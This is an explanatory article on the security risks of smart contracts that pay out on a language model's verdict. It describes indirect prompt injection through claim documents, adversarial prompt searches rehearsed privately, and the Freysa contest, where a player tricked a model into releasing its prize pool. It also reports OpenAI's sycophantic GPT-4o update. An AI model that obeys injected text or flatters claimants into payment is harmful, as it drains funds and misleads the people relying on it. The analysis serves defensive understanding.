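# Security risks of letting language models make decisions in blockchain smart contracts

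## What does it mean for a smart contract to rely on a language model?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and moves it automatically according to its own rules. Traditionally, those rules have depended on conditions a computer can check exactly, such as whether a date has passed or a price has crossed a threshold. In the last few years, several projects have let a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, supply the fact or judgement the rule depends on. The model may decide which side of a bet won, whether a freelancer delivered the promised work, or whether an insurance claim is valid. The contract then pays out, often without a person checking the decision first.

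Relying on language models in smart contracts is a new practice. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the overlap between AI and cryptocurrency and concludes that the two have barely begun to combine in a meaningful way. But some of the infrastructure is now live, and its security depends on a few technical facts about blockchains and models.

### Why a contract cannot simply call a model

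A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, maintained by many computers that don't have to trust one another. Computers called validators check new transactions and vote on what enters the record. Once they have accepted a transaction, nobody can normally reverse it.

A smart contract is stored on the blockchain and has its own balance. When someone sends it a transaction, every validator runs the contract's code separately, and the validators then compare results. Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, the same transaction gives the same result wherever and whenever a validator runs it. This repetition would be wasteful in ordinary computing, but validators do it so that nobody has to trust a single computer's result.

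Contracts on conventional blockchains can use only information that is already on the chain, because validators must all get the same result when they run a contract. Suppose a contract could look up an exchange rate on a web page. One validator might load the page at noon and read 1.08, while another loads it a second later and reads 1.09. They would compute different payments, although neither is faulty, and could not agree on the next entry in the record. A validator that joins a year later and replays the history might find that the page is gone.

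A language model makes it even harder for validators to reach the same result. It takes in a text prompt and produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. So the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to PAY and 10% to REJECT, and ten validators each draw their own answer. The chance that all ten match is 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, some validators' ledgers would record that the claimant was paid and others would not.

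Developers can make a model's answers much more consistent by switching off the random draw and always taking the most probable token. Small numerical differences between processors can still change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable, and an operator who updates the model without notice also changes the answers. The evidence can vary too. Miyara, in *Trusting Trust in the Age of AI*, gives the example of two retrieved documents that put the Eiffel Tower at 984 and 965 feet. A model may alternate between the figures or average them.

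### Oracles and the oracle problem

Smart contracts usually get around this restriction with an oracle, a service that brings them information from outside the blockchain. The oracle looks up the exchange rate once and puts it on the chain in a transaction, so every validator reads the same number. Contracts depend on oracles for stock prices, sports results and flight times. Allen and colleagues include AXA's Fizzy, an insurance product for delayed flights, among their examples.

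Validators can confirm that a message came from the oracle and that the contract processed it correctly, but they cannot check whether the message is true, for example whether a flight was really late. This is called the oracle problem, because a system built to avoid trusting an intermediary has to trust one after all. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) traces the unease back to the early Bitcoin developers, some of whom called using outside data "cheating".

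Caldarelli describes earlier attempts to fix this problem, and the same ideas return with language models. An early service named Oraclize used isolated hardware and cryptographic proofs to show that data had come unaltered from a given source. This addressed tampering in transit, but the source data could still be false, and Oraclize itself remained a single point of failure. Orisi, a Bitcoin project, spread the job among several reporters. However, reporters can collude, and where they are anonymous, one person can pose as many of them (a Sybil attack). Truthcoin, which dates from 2014, tried to make lying unprofitable, and its developers were still working on it in 2025.

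Caldarelli argues that the danger of using an oracle grows with how much a contract depends on outside information that nobody can verify. For example, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology puts a digitally signed diploma on a blockchain, the signature does not prove that the student earned it. Still, few people would doubt the diploma, because they already trust the university and a forger cannot produce its signature.

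An AI oracle is an oracle whose answer comes from a language model. It is appealing because it can handle questions for which no data feed exists. A few lines of code can check whether a flight delay exceeds a threshold, but deciding whether a burst pipe counts as accidental damage under an insurance policy means reading the policy and judging the claim, which until recently only a person could do.

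Caldarelli argues that AI cannot solve the oracle problem. It may improve an oracle by helping to compare sources, spot anomalies and extract facts from text, but the model still cannot independently verify its inputs. This seems right, however capable models become. A model that reads a report about a damaged kitchen cannot inspect the kitchen itself. A better model will notice more inconsistencies in such reports, but that does not help against a forged report that has none.

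### One insurance claim, step by step

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, an insurance contract on a blockchain holds $500,000, enough to pay 100 valid claims at $5,000 each. The policy covers accidental damage. To claim, a policyholder submits a written account of what happened and a link to a repair report. A language model reads both and answers PAY or REJECT.

The claim begins as a transaction to the contract. The contract's code checks what it can, such as whether the policy is in force and whether the claim is a duplicate. It then posts a question as a public entry on the chain, with the claim number, the account and the link. The code cannot pause mid-transaction to wait for an answer, so the transaction ends and the claim stays open.

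An off-chain service, a program that runs on ordinary computers outside the blockchain, watches for such entries. It downloads the repair report and assembles the prompt, which typically starts with fixed instructions ("decide whether this claim meets the policy"), followed by the policy terms, the claimant's account and the text of the report. Harder questions can require more elaborate preparation. Miyara of Chaos Labs, a company that builds oracles, describes a system that handles questions about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The system splits a question into smaller queries for several AI agents and merges their findings into one report.

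Most of the security problems start in this step. The model receives its instructions and the claimant's material as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably makes it treat only the instructions as orders and the material as evidence. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in material that the model reads, such as a web page or, here, the repair report behind the link.

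The model then writes its reply, perhaps a paragraph of reasoning that ends in PAY. The service parses this reply, extracting the verdict and putting it into a fixed format that the contract can use. It also needs a rule for replies that contain both verdict words or neither. The service signs the result with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold, and sends it to the contract in a second transaction. Chaos Labs' system also ends with a signed, machine-readable message that a contract can use to settle the bet.

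Finally, the contract checks that the signature belongs to the service, that the claim is still open and that the verdict is PAY. If all three are true, it transfers $5,000. This is the decision point, the step at which a contract acts on a model's answer. Every validator can repeat the check and get the same result, because the model's answer is now data on the chain. The validators confirm that the service signed the word PAY, but they don't check whether the claim deserved payment.

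Projects divide the work differently. In *ThinkChain*, a small open-source project, the contract builds the prompt and decodes the reply on the chain, and outside operators only run the model, for a fee in Ethereum's currency. This makes the prompt easier to inspect but doesn't restrict what a claimant writes into it.

### Four designs

In the simplest arrangement, just described, an oracle relays one model's answer and the contract checks only who signed it. The insurer and its customers must trust the operator to use the promised model and prompt and to pass on the real reply. The contract can pay at once, or it can treat the answer as a proposal that stands unless someone challenges it in time, which is known as an optimistic oracle. Chaos Labs' product Edge is an example from prediction markets, with the 2024 US presidential election as its showcase. Several agents contribute to Edge's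 answer, but the contract still receives one report from one company. Miyara's account dates from around that election, and it is unclear whether Edge still settles markets this way in late 2026.

A stricter design adds verified inference, which provides evidence that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input. The evidence often comes from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can attest which program it ran. Allen and colleagues expect many of the AI tools that contracts use to run inside oracles that rely on this hardware, mainly because it can handle large computations with tolerable overhead. In the insurance case, the operator could no longer substitute a cheaper model or change a REJECT to a PAY without invalidating the evidence, provided the hardware is secure.

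Ritual, a company in New York, has built this into its own blockchain, where a contract can request a model's answer through a built-in function. According to Ritual Foundation documentation, every validator re-executes ordinary operations such as token transfers, but calls to language models and websites run only once, inside isolated hardware. The company's press release, *Ritual Launches AI-Native Layer 1 for Autonomous Agents* (Brave New Coin, 2026), dates the network's launch to 26 October 2026 and reports over 40 million transactions on the public test network that preceded it. That figure includes every kind of transaction, so it doesn't show how many contracts let a model decide about money. The chain is also only a few weeks old and has had little time to attract serious attackers.

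GenLayer instead designs its blockchain to handle disagreement between models. In the design GenLayer describes, each validator connects to a different language model. One validator, chosen at random, proposes a result, and a group of others votes on it. A participant who objects can appeal to a new group by putting up a bond, a deposit that is lost if the appeal fails. The insurance contract would then pay when a majority accepts the result, rather than when one operator signs it. GenLayer lists prediction markets, payments to freelancers and dispute resolution among the intended uses.

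GenLayer appears to have still been on test networks in late 2026. A test network is a version of a blockchain used for trials, normally with tokens of no real value, while the mainnet carries real money. The first test network, Asimov, opened to validators in June 2025 (GenLayer, 2025). The roadmap that GenLayer published in early 2026 had three stages: Asimov for the infrastructure, Bradbury for experiments with the models, and Clarke as the release candidate. It planned final security audits once Clarke was running, and the mainnet launch after the audits. Bradbury has since opened to developers and validators, according to Stakely, a company that runs validators.

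GenLayer has had some real use in the meantime. VentureBeat's *GenLayer launches a new method to incentivize people to market your brand* describes Rally, a marketing service in which AI validators assess content submitted to promotional campaigns. Rally started as a beta release alongside Asimov. According to GenLayer's roadmap, some projects already run in production on its Studio. The Studio is a centralised simulation of the network, so those projects may show demand, but they do not test independent validators with money at stake.

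In the fourth design, an AI agent starts the transaction, rather than a contract calling a model. The agent is a language model that software lets act in repeated steps. It holds a wallet, so it controls the private key to an account and can sign transactions, and the blockchain treats its signature like anyone else's. Algithami stresses that, as with cash, whoever can sign with such a key controls the assets, and no provider can revoke the permission afterwards. Ritual's new chain also offers such agents, which have their own wallets and can keep running without the person who created them. According to Brave New Coin, Ritual suggests that they could manage a treasury or run a paid service for months or years.

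The two kinds of system are starting to be combined. In July 2026, a group of 27 companies led by GenLayer launched Internet Court, which The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes as an open standard for resolving disputes between AI agents that trade on behalf of people or businesses. AI would also judge these disputes.

The security difference is how much damage a bad answer can do. The model in the insurance contract chooses between two words, and at worst, one wrong word releases $5,000 to one claimant. An agent with an unrestricted key to the same $500,000 could send all of it to any address in a single transaction.

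## What can go wrong when one model makes the decision?

Many validators check the insurance contract's code, but in the simplest design a single model decides whether the claimant gets $5,000. GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* warns that such a model "acts much like a centralized system", even though the application runs on a decentralised network. GenLayer has a commercial reason to stress this weakness, because it sells a blockchain on which several models vote.

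The argument is still right about the decision itself. An attacker doesn't need to corrupt a majority of validators to get the money, because the validators will carry out any answer that arrives with a valid signature. Doubling the number of validators would make the payment record harder to tamper with but wouldn't make the decision any safer.

The word "centralized" covers two dependencies. The contract depends on whoever runs the model, usually the company that built it, and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that determine its answers. If ten independent operators each ran a copy of the same downloadable model, no company could switch the service off, but a text that led one copy to a wrong decision would probably do the same to all ten. The contract's code still limits each payment to $5,000.

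### Outages

Most developers reach a commercial model through its API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers. When the API fails, claims stop, even if the blockchain is still working. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other blockchains have had several. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported on its status page that its API had 99.46% uptime over the 90 days to 26 August 2026, or nearly 12 hours of downtime.

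Individual outages are usually short. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* (2025) records one in October 2025 that took about two hours and twenty minutes to fix. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists 78 minutes of raised error rates across the current Claude models. Someone with a burst pipe can wait 78 minutes for a decision, but a lending contract may need a faster one on whether to sell a borrower's collateral in a falling market.

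A backup model from another company helps unless both models fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the outages affected the APIs for both Claude and Grok, so a contract that used one as the backup for the other could have lost both. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed a failure at its Memphis computing centre, which also affected other companies that use the site. Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the three outages, and Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to fail at once.

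The provider and the data centres it rents have the power to cut off the model's answers. A contract can set a deadline and detect that no answer has arrived, but it can't tell whether the provider failed, the oracle operator's own server failed, or the operator is withholding an answer it dislikes. The harm depends largely on the contract's rule for missing answers. If a missing answer counts as REJECT, honest claimants lose money they are owed during an outage. If it counts as PAY, a fraudster can file a false claim and will be paid if an outage happens. Keeping the claim open avoids both mistakes but delays the decision.

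### Retired and altered models

An insurance policy can outlast the model that judges its claims. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, about sixteen months after its first version. The company promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Yet it announced the retirement of two dated versions of GPT-4o only three months ahead, on 14 October 2026.

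The retirement date can also depend on who hosts the model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, it retired standard deployments of one of those GPT-4o versions on 31 March 2026. OpenAI's own API will keep the same version until January 2027. Once Azure retires a model, every request returns an error, so the oracle operator is almost certain to notice. But if the contract's code names the model and nobody has the right to change that code, the money may be stuck.

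The operator can usually switch to a newer model, but this creates a less visible problem, because the new model may apply the same policy differently. Suppose 200 people each claim $5,000 from the $500,000 pool. If the old model approves 45% of them, the contract makes 90 payments and has $50,000 left. If the new model approves 55%, 110 people are entitled to payment, but the money runs out after 100. This can happen without any change to the contract's code and with a valid signature on every answer.

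The operator may not even know that the model has changed, because some model names are aliases that the provider can point at a new model at any time. On 7 October 2026, for example, OpenAI changed the model behind the name "chat-latest". OpenAI recommends other models for production use, and a careful operator would request a fixed, dated version, which prevents silent replacement until the provider retires it.

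One well-documented change in a model's behaviour followed an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, for instance by validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

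No smart contract is known to have depended on that version. Still, a model with the same fault could plausibly be too generous to a claimant who writes a distressed account of a ruined kitchen. The contract would receive only more PAY answers, which a cold winter might equally cause. The oracle operator has a better chance of noticing the fault, because it can keep a set of old claims with agreed verdicts and run them through the model every day. OpenAI advises customers to compare outputs on representative requests before they switch models. But such tests can miss the fault, as OpenAI's own far larger set did with the April update.

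### Refusals

A provider can also refuse to serve a contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in areas such as insurance and finance without human review. A contract that pays or rejects claims with no person involved would seem to break this rule. The policies also prohibit "real money gambling", which may cover settling a prediction market, depending on how OpenAI interprets the term.

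Anthropic's *Usage Policy* instead requires a qualified person to review the outcome of an insurance claim unless the decision is wholly favourable to the claimant, as when the insurer pays in full. The hypothetical contract could therefore pay automatically on Claude's answer, where the law allows it, but a person would need to review each REJECT. This makes sense as protection for policyholders, but it does little to protect the $500,000 pool, because a fraudster wants a PAY decision, which the policy doesn't require anyone to review.

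These rules can change during the life of a contract. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes an earlier version in which the requirements for high-risk uses applied only when a model's output was consumer-facing, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Anthropic's products for such recommendations. Both companies monitor use and can cut off a customer.

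A customer can also lose access by mistake. According to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), an error in October 2026 led Anthropic to pause some organisations for reaching spending limits they had not reached, and its API refused their requests.

A suspended account affects the contract in the same way as an outage. A single refused request is harder to handle. A claim that describes an arson attack might trigger a safety filter, and the model might reply that it can't help. If the oracle's software treats a reply without a verdict as REJECT, an honest claimant loses because of the subject of the claim.

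The provider has this power but accepts little responsibility. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, customers are "solely responsible" for how they use the model's outputs and for checking their accuracy. If a refusal or a wrong answer costs the insurance pool money, the pool or the oracle operator would normally bear the loss.

### Stolen keys and outside pressure

A hacker or a government could take control of the decision at several points, and the damage depends on which point they reach. The least dangerous one is probably the API key, the password-like code that identifies the oracle operator to the model provider. A thief could use the key to run up charges until the account reaches its limit, which would stop payments, but couldn't change an answer with the key alone.

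Whoever controls the prompt can change which claims get paid. Changing "pay for accidental damage" to "pay for any damage" takes one word, and if the prompt is stored off-chain, the change leaves no trace on the blockchain. An intruder or rogue employee at the model provider could have the same effect by altering the model or its replies, and a court could order the provider to do so. A thief with the oracle's signing key could bypass the model. If 100 claims were open, the thief could sign PAY for each and empty the pool.

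The contract can't detect any of these changes to an answer, although verified inference would expose some of them.

An AI agent with its own wallet puts even more power in one place. *SoK*, a survey of AI agents for blockchains (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), points out that such agents often need access to users' private keys, which makes them a target.

### One exploit against many contracts

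When many contracts rely on the same model, a weakness in it becomes more valuable to attackers. GenLayer describes attackers who keep changing a prompt with random characters until one version produces the answer they want. The search can be expensive, but the attacker only has to do it once. If it costs $20,000 and an insurance contract pays $5,000 per claim, the attacker would need four false claims against that contract to break even. If 40 such contracts use the same model and similar instructions, one false claim against each could bring in $200,000.

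The attacker can also practise in private. Any paying customer can usually query a commercial model, so the attacker doesn't need to test attempts on the contracts themselves. If the model is downloadable, the attacker can run the search on their own computer, where no provider sees the requests. A text that works on one contract may work less well on another, because contracts have different prompts and policies. But if the claimant's account appears on the chain, as in the insurance example, a successful text is public as soon as the attacker uses it, and other people can copy it.

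As GenLayer points out, an attacker who fools the model has not broken into the contract. The code works as its developers intended, so an audit would find nothing wrong with it. Each contract receives one ordinary PAY. Someone who watches all 40 contracts might notice the same strange passage in each claim, but a single contract would not normally check the others. The model provider is in the best position to fix the weakness for all of them, but the contracts cannot force it to.

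### How this differs from a price feed

Smart contracts have had a similar problem for years. A lending contract may rely on one service for the price of a cryptocurrency, and that service can go offline, lose its signing key or report a false price. A contract with a single price feed is already centralised in GenLayer's sense.

A wrong price is easier to catch than a wrong decision on an insurance claim. The contract can compare the price with other feeds or pause if it jumps by 50% in a minute. It can't use a similar limit to flag a wrong PAY or REJECT, because both answers are always plausible. Anyone can also confirm that a feed was wrong by looking up yesterday's market price, whereas reasonable people may still disagree about a burst pipe claim after reading the whole file.

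The larger difference is that part of the insurance contract's rule is in the model's weights. In the lending contract, the rule is a line of code, such as "sell the collateral if the price falls below $2,000", and the feed supplies only the price. The insurance policy covers "accidental damage", but the model decides what counts as accidental damage in each case. If the model is available only through an API, outsiders can't examine its weights at all. If it is downloadable, they can copy and test it, but nobody can read through billions of numbers and work out how the model will treat every future claim.

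A human claims adjuster's mind can't be inspected either, but insurance has long managed with human judgement, partly because a claimant can complain to a manager or go to court before a mistake becomes final. A contract that pays as soon as a model answers removes that opportunity.

### The case for a central provider

A company that controls a model can also repair it for everyone. In April 2025, about two days after OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update to ChatGPT, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took around 24 hours. That is quick for software, but it may not be quick enough for a contract whose payments are irreversible. In a network of independent operators, each would have had to make the change separately.

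A provider also sees requests from many customers at once, so it may spot an attack that looks harmless in any one contract's requests. It can refuse to serve contracts that pay people to commit crimes, which Allen and colleagues call "rogue" smart contracts and treat as a future risk. In their example, someone deposits a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. The hard part is paying the right criminal without anyone having to trust anyone else.

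Before the crime, the vandal chooses a distinctive detail, such as a red balloon, and sends the contract a cryptographic commitment, which hides the detail but prevents the vandal from changing it later. The vandal then flies a red balloon from the monument, waits for the news reports and reveals the detail to the contract. The contract queries a language model through an oracle to check whether the reports mention a red balloon, and pays if the model's answer is yes. Only someone who planned the crime could have known the detail in advance. The contract needs the model because ordinary contract code cannot read the news. Allen and colleagues suggest that similar contracts could buy stolen company secrets, using a model to judge their value.

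Investigators can trace payments and blacklist the funds, as they do with other cryptocurrency crime. Allen and colleagues suggest a further safeguard at the oracle, which could pass on the model's refusal when a request looks dangerous. The model would need context, because a question about balloons in the news looks harmless by itself. Showing the model the contract's code might reveal the purpose, but it would still miss some rogue contracts and reject some legitimate ones.

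Ari Juels, who edited the survey with Giulia Fanti, discussed the same danger in *Can AI Weaponize Blockchain Smart Contracts?*, an episode of the Epicenter podcast that lists him as chief scientist at Chainlink Labs. The company builds oracles, so Juels has a professional interest in their role as gatekeepers. But the survey acknowledges that this safeguard could fail, because someone could set up a rogue oracle that resists censorship, and criminals would use that one instead. Censorship resistance would protect the vandal as well as an honest claimant who might otherwise be refused arbitrarily.

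Refusals by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are an even weaker barrier. Finding a red balloon in a news report is easy, so a rogue oracle could do it with a downloadable model that no provider can switch off.

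## Why are contracts that hold money attractive to attackers?

Someone who tricks the model behind the insurance contract gets $5,000, while tricking an ordinary chatbot into breaking its rules usually yields only some forbidden text. Fraudsters deceive human claims adjusters too, but a conventional insurer knows who its customers are, takes days to pay and can sue to recover the money. A smart contract that pays out based on a model's answer usually has none of these protections.

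### Public money and anonymous claimants

Anyone can look up a contract's balance before deciding whether to attack it, and the balance seems to be the main factor in how much a thief can take. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by Anthropic and MATS, studied 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They found that the proceeds of an attack depended mostly on how much money the contract held and had no meaningful link to the complexity of its code.

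An attacker can also read the code. Every contract's compiled code is on the chain, and many developers publish the more readable source. If the contract builds its prompt on the chain, as ThinkChain does, the attacker can read the prompt too.

The attacker also doesn't need to give a name. Allen and colleagues list opening accounts and transferring funds without identification among the defining features of cryptocurrency. Unless an insurance contract requires identity documents, a fraudster whose claim fails can buy another policy under a new pseudonym.

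Finally, payments are almost always irreversible. A rare exception came after attackers stole an estimated $75 million from Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain, on 30 August 2026. Cronos has at most 100 validators, few enough to agree quickly. According to TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026), they stopped the chain within minutes and restored it to its state before the attack. This reversed about $68.7 million of the theft, but roughly $6 million had already reached Ethereum, where Cronos validators could not reverse the transfers.

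Validators are unlikely to rewind a blockchain to recover $5,000 paid out on a false claim. Rewinding would also cancel other people's transactions, which would do far more harm than the theft.

### The attacker's sum

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, brings in *G* if it does, and costs *c* either way. The attacker's expected profit per attempt is

*pG* − *c*.

In the insurance example, *G* is $5,000. If each false claim costs $20 to prepare and submit and 1% of them succeed, the attacker makes an average of 0.01 × $5,000 − $20 = $30 per attempt. The attacker breaks even when *p* = *c*/*G* = 0.4%, so a model that rejects 99.5% of false claims would still be profitable to attack.

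Most attempts fail, but the attacker can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts cost $2,000 and have a 63% chance of producing at least one payment. With 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. If every attempt required a new $50 policy, *c* would be $70 and the break-even success rate would rise to 1.4%. Bonds also raise the attacker's costs, and payout caps reduce the gain.

A 1% failure rate might be acceptable in a chatbot. If 10,000 people ask it ordinary questions, about 100 get a bad answer, and most of them ignore it or ask again. The failures fall on roughly random users, and nobody earns anything by causing more of them. In the insurance contract, attackers look for inputs that make the model fail and then reuse them. A developer who measures a 1% error rate on honest claims therefore hasn't measured *p*, which could be much higher for claims written to deceive the model.

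### Private rehearsal

The attacker can raise *p* before submitting anything by testing claims on their own copy of the model. Suppose they test 1,000 versions of a false claim at five cents each, for a total of $50, and 1% of them work. If half of those ten also work on the real contract, choosing from them raises *p* from 1% to 50%, and the expected profit on the next claim is $2,480 before subtracting the $50 for testing.

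Rehearsal also hides the attack. The contract receives only one or two claims that look much like any others, instead of about 100 suspicious claims for each one that succeeds, which somebody might notice.

The practice copy has to resemble the real system. The results are less reliable if the prompt is secret, the model is a different version, or the attacker can't control the repair reports. But keeping the prompt secret is difficult when customers need to know the rules that decide their claims. Attackers can rehearse against the code around the model almost exactly, because anyone can copy a public blockchain's current state and run transactions on the copy without touching real money.

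### Losses from manipulated oracles

Attackers were stealing from contracts through oracles long before language models were involved. They typically distort the market price that an oracle reports, and the contract then runs as written using the misleading price.

The best-known figures are for 2022. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, estimated that attackers took $386.2 million in 41 such attacks that year (The Daily Hodl, 2023). QuillAudits' *Oracle Failures in DeFi* gives $403.2 million for 41 attacks, and Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) also puts the losses at over $400 million.

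Later figures are hard to compare. Crypto News Navigator counts 13 price-manipulation incidents and $65 million in losses over a year that appears to be 2025. TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, lists a May 2025 theft from a service called Cetus as a price manipulation even larger than Tectonic's, so it must classify thefts differently. By the end of August 2026, TRM Labs had recorded 32 price-manipulation attacks that year and called the total an all-time high, although Chainalysis had counted more in 2022.

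TRM Labs counted price manipulation in about one in eight hacks in 2026, up from one in 17 in 2022, but its share of the stolen money stayed flat. Besides Tectonic, the victims included Moonwell, a lending service that lost $8.7 million in August. The security company Halborn (2026) reports that the exchange Ostium lost about $18 million, or as much as $24 million by some estimates, in a separate oracle attack in July.

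Defences against conventional attacks have improved. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* puts losses from decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services built from smart contracts, at $2.62 billion in 2022, $534 million in 2024 and $680 million in 2025. Attacks that use flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, caused 54% of losses in 2020 but less than 1% by 2025. FXStreet (2026) reports that Immunefi partly credits better oracle designs for the decline. Those designs protect prices but would do little for a contract that depends on a judgement about whether a burst pipe was an accident.

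Total cryptocurrency theft in 2026 appears much higher. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated news article, cites Immunefi for a figure of $8.84 billion from January to November. Breached infrastructure and stolen keys account for $7.3 billion of that, so most of the money was not stolen through faulty contracts or manipulated oracles.

### AI agents are making attacks cheaper

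Finding a flaw in a contract used to require a skilled person's time. AI agents can now do some of this work for a few dollars, and researchers have run them on private copies of blockchains to measure how much the agents could steal.

Xiao and colleagues gave agents up to an hour to find and exploit a flaw in each of 405 contracts. Ten models together succeeded on 207, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. The models might have read about many of the real thefts from these contracts during training, so contracts that attackers robbed after the training data ended are a better test. Three models succeeded on 19 of those and took up to $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts.

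Thieves don't know in advance which contracts have flaws, so in October 2025 the researchers ran agents on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known vulnerability. OpenAI's GPT-5 found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. In the attacker's sum, *p* was 0.07% and the average *G* was $1,847, which left a profit of about eight cents per contract examined.

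The eight-cent margin was tiny but positive, and costs were falling quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70%. Even a small sum was enough to attract a real thief, who independently used one of the two flaws to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in June 2026 on 541 past thefts. For 200 of these, they told the agent the type of flaw and the function containing it, then gave it 30 minutes to write a working attack. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulated money at an average cost of $2.39 per contract. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, took $44.7 million at $0.37 per contract.

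These sums greatly overstate what a thief could expect to earn, because every contract in the test had a flaw and the agents knew where it was. When agents had to identify the flaw themselves, the best one named both its type and its location in 37.5% of cases. Scores on that task were 12 to 16 percentage points lower for thefts that happened in 2025 or later, which the models could not have seen in training.

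*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found much weaker performance in March 2026. Five agents had six hours for each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable attack. Agents often gave up after repeated failures or misunderstood how several contracts worked together. Results evidently depend a lot on which contracts are chosen and what help the agents receive. Still, the low costs in the other two studies are hard to dismiss, and models have improved since March.

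Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) describes two thefts in April that took almost $600 million in total. According to TRM Labs, the attackers appear to have used AI to choose targets and design the attacks.

All of these agents were looking for mistakes in code, which is a different task from writing a false claim that a language model will accept. But in both tasks, an attacker benefits from trying many variations and learning from each failure, which software can do cheaply. If automation reduced the cost of making a false insurance claim from $20 to $2, the break-even success rate would fall from 0.4% to 0.04%.

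### The Freysa contest

Apart from the theft involving the chatbot Grok and the trading service Bankr, there are few public cases of people getting real money by persuading a model. The clearest is Freysa, a contest that opened on 22 November 2024. Its developers put a language model in charge of a prize pool, instructed it never to release the money, and invited the public to persuade it to do so.

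Players paid for each message in ether, Ethereum's currency. The first message cost $10, and the fee rose by 0.78% with every message, up to $4,500. The pool began at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, and received 70% of each fee. Messages could contain at most 1,000 characters, according to Starlog. After 1,500 attempts, a timer would start, and if an hour then passed without a message, the game would end without a winner. The last player would receive 10% of the pool, and all participants would share the rest in proportion to how many messages they had sent.

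The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reported on 29 November that the 482nd message had won the Freysa contest. By then, 195 people had taken part, and the pool held $47,316.05. The Block puts the final fee at $449.22, while the software developer Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, gives $444.36. The difference may reflect changes in the price of ether.

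Earlier players had posed as security auditors or made emotional and philosophical appeals. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, the winner instead misled the model into treating the command for releasing the prize as one that also accepted incoming money. When the winner then offered a $100 donation, the model used the command to accept it, which released the whole pool.

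One success in 482 attempts is a rate of about 0.2%. That single failure was enough to lose everything, although a model that resisted 99.8% of attacks would do very well in most chatbot safety tests. The fee rose steeply, but this deterred attackers less than one might expect because the prize grew too. At the start, a player needed a success rate of about 0.33% to break even ($10 divided by $3,000). By the end, the fee was 45 times higher, but the break-even rate had risen only to about 0.95%.

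Willison points out that anyone could inspect the prompt and source code. A player could therefore have rebuilt the game and practised without paying the fee, though it is unclear whether the winner did.

The developers changed the rules in later rounds, but players kept winning. The second round capped the fee at $20 and paid $12,920.08 to someone who used a similar approach. In the third, players had to get the model to say "I love you" for a prize of $20,843.04. The developers hid the model's instructions at first, then revealed them gradually over seven days. Nearly 200 people were willing to pay for a small chance at a visible prize, but the games invited people to attack, so they don't show how often criminals would target an insurance contract.

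### Traceable thieves and small pools

Anyone can watch where money stolen from a public ledger goes, which is a big drawback for the thief. Investigators can alert the exchanges where the thief might try to convert it into ordinary currency. But thieves usually move large sums between blockchains and through services that don't check identities, according to TRM Labs, which sells tracing software. Few victims would pay for such an investigation over a $5,000 claim.

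Victims sometimes get part of their money back. The security company CertiK recorded $177.8 million returned after 18 incidents in the first half of 2024, about 15% of the period's losses, according to its *2024 Q2H1 Hack3d Report* (2024). Recoveries were smaller in early 2026. CryptoRank's *DeFi Hacks Top $137M in Early 2026 as Security Failures Mount* (2026) reports that only $9 million had been recovered. Occasionally, well-meaning hackers take the money before an attacker can. This happened with the other new flaw that Xiao and colleagues found, when an anonymous hacker removed the money at risk and returned it to its owners.

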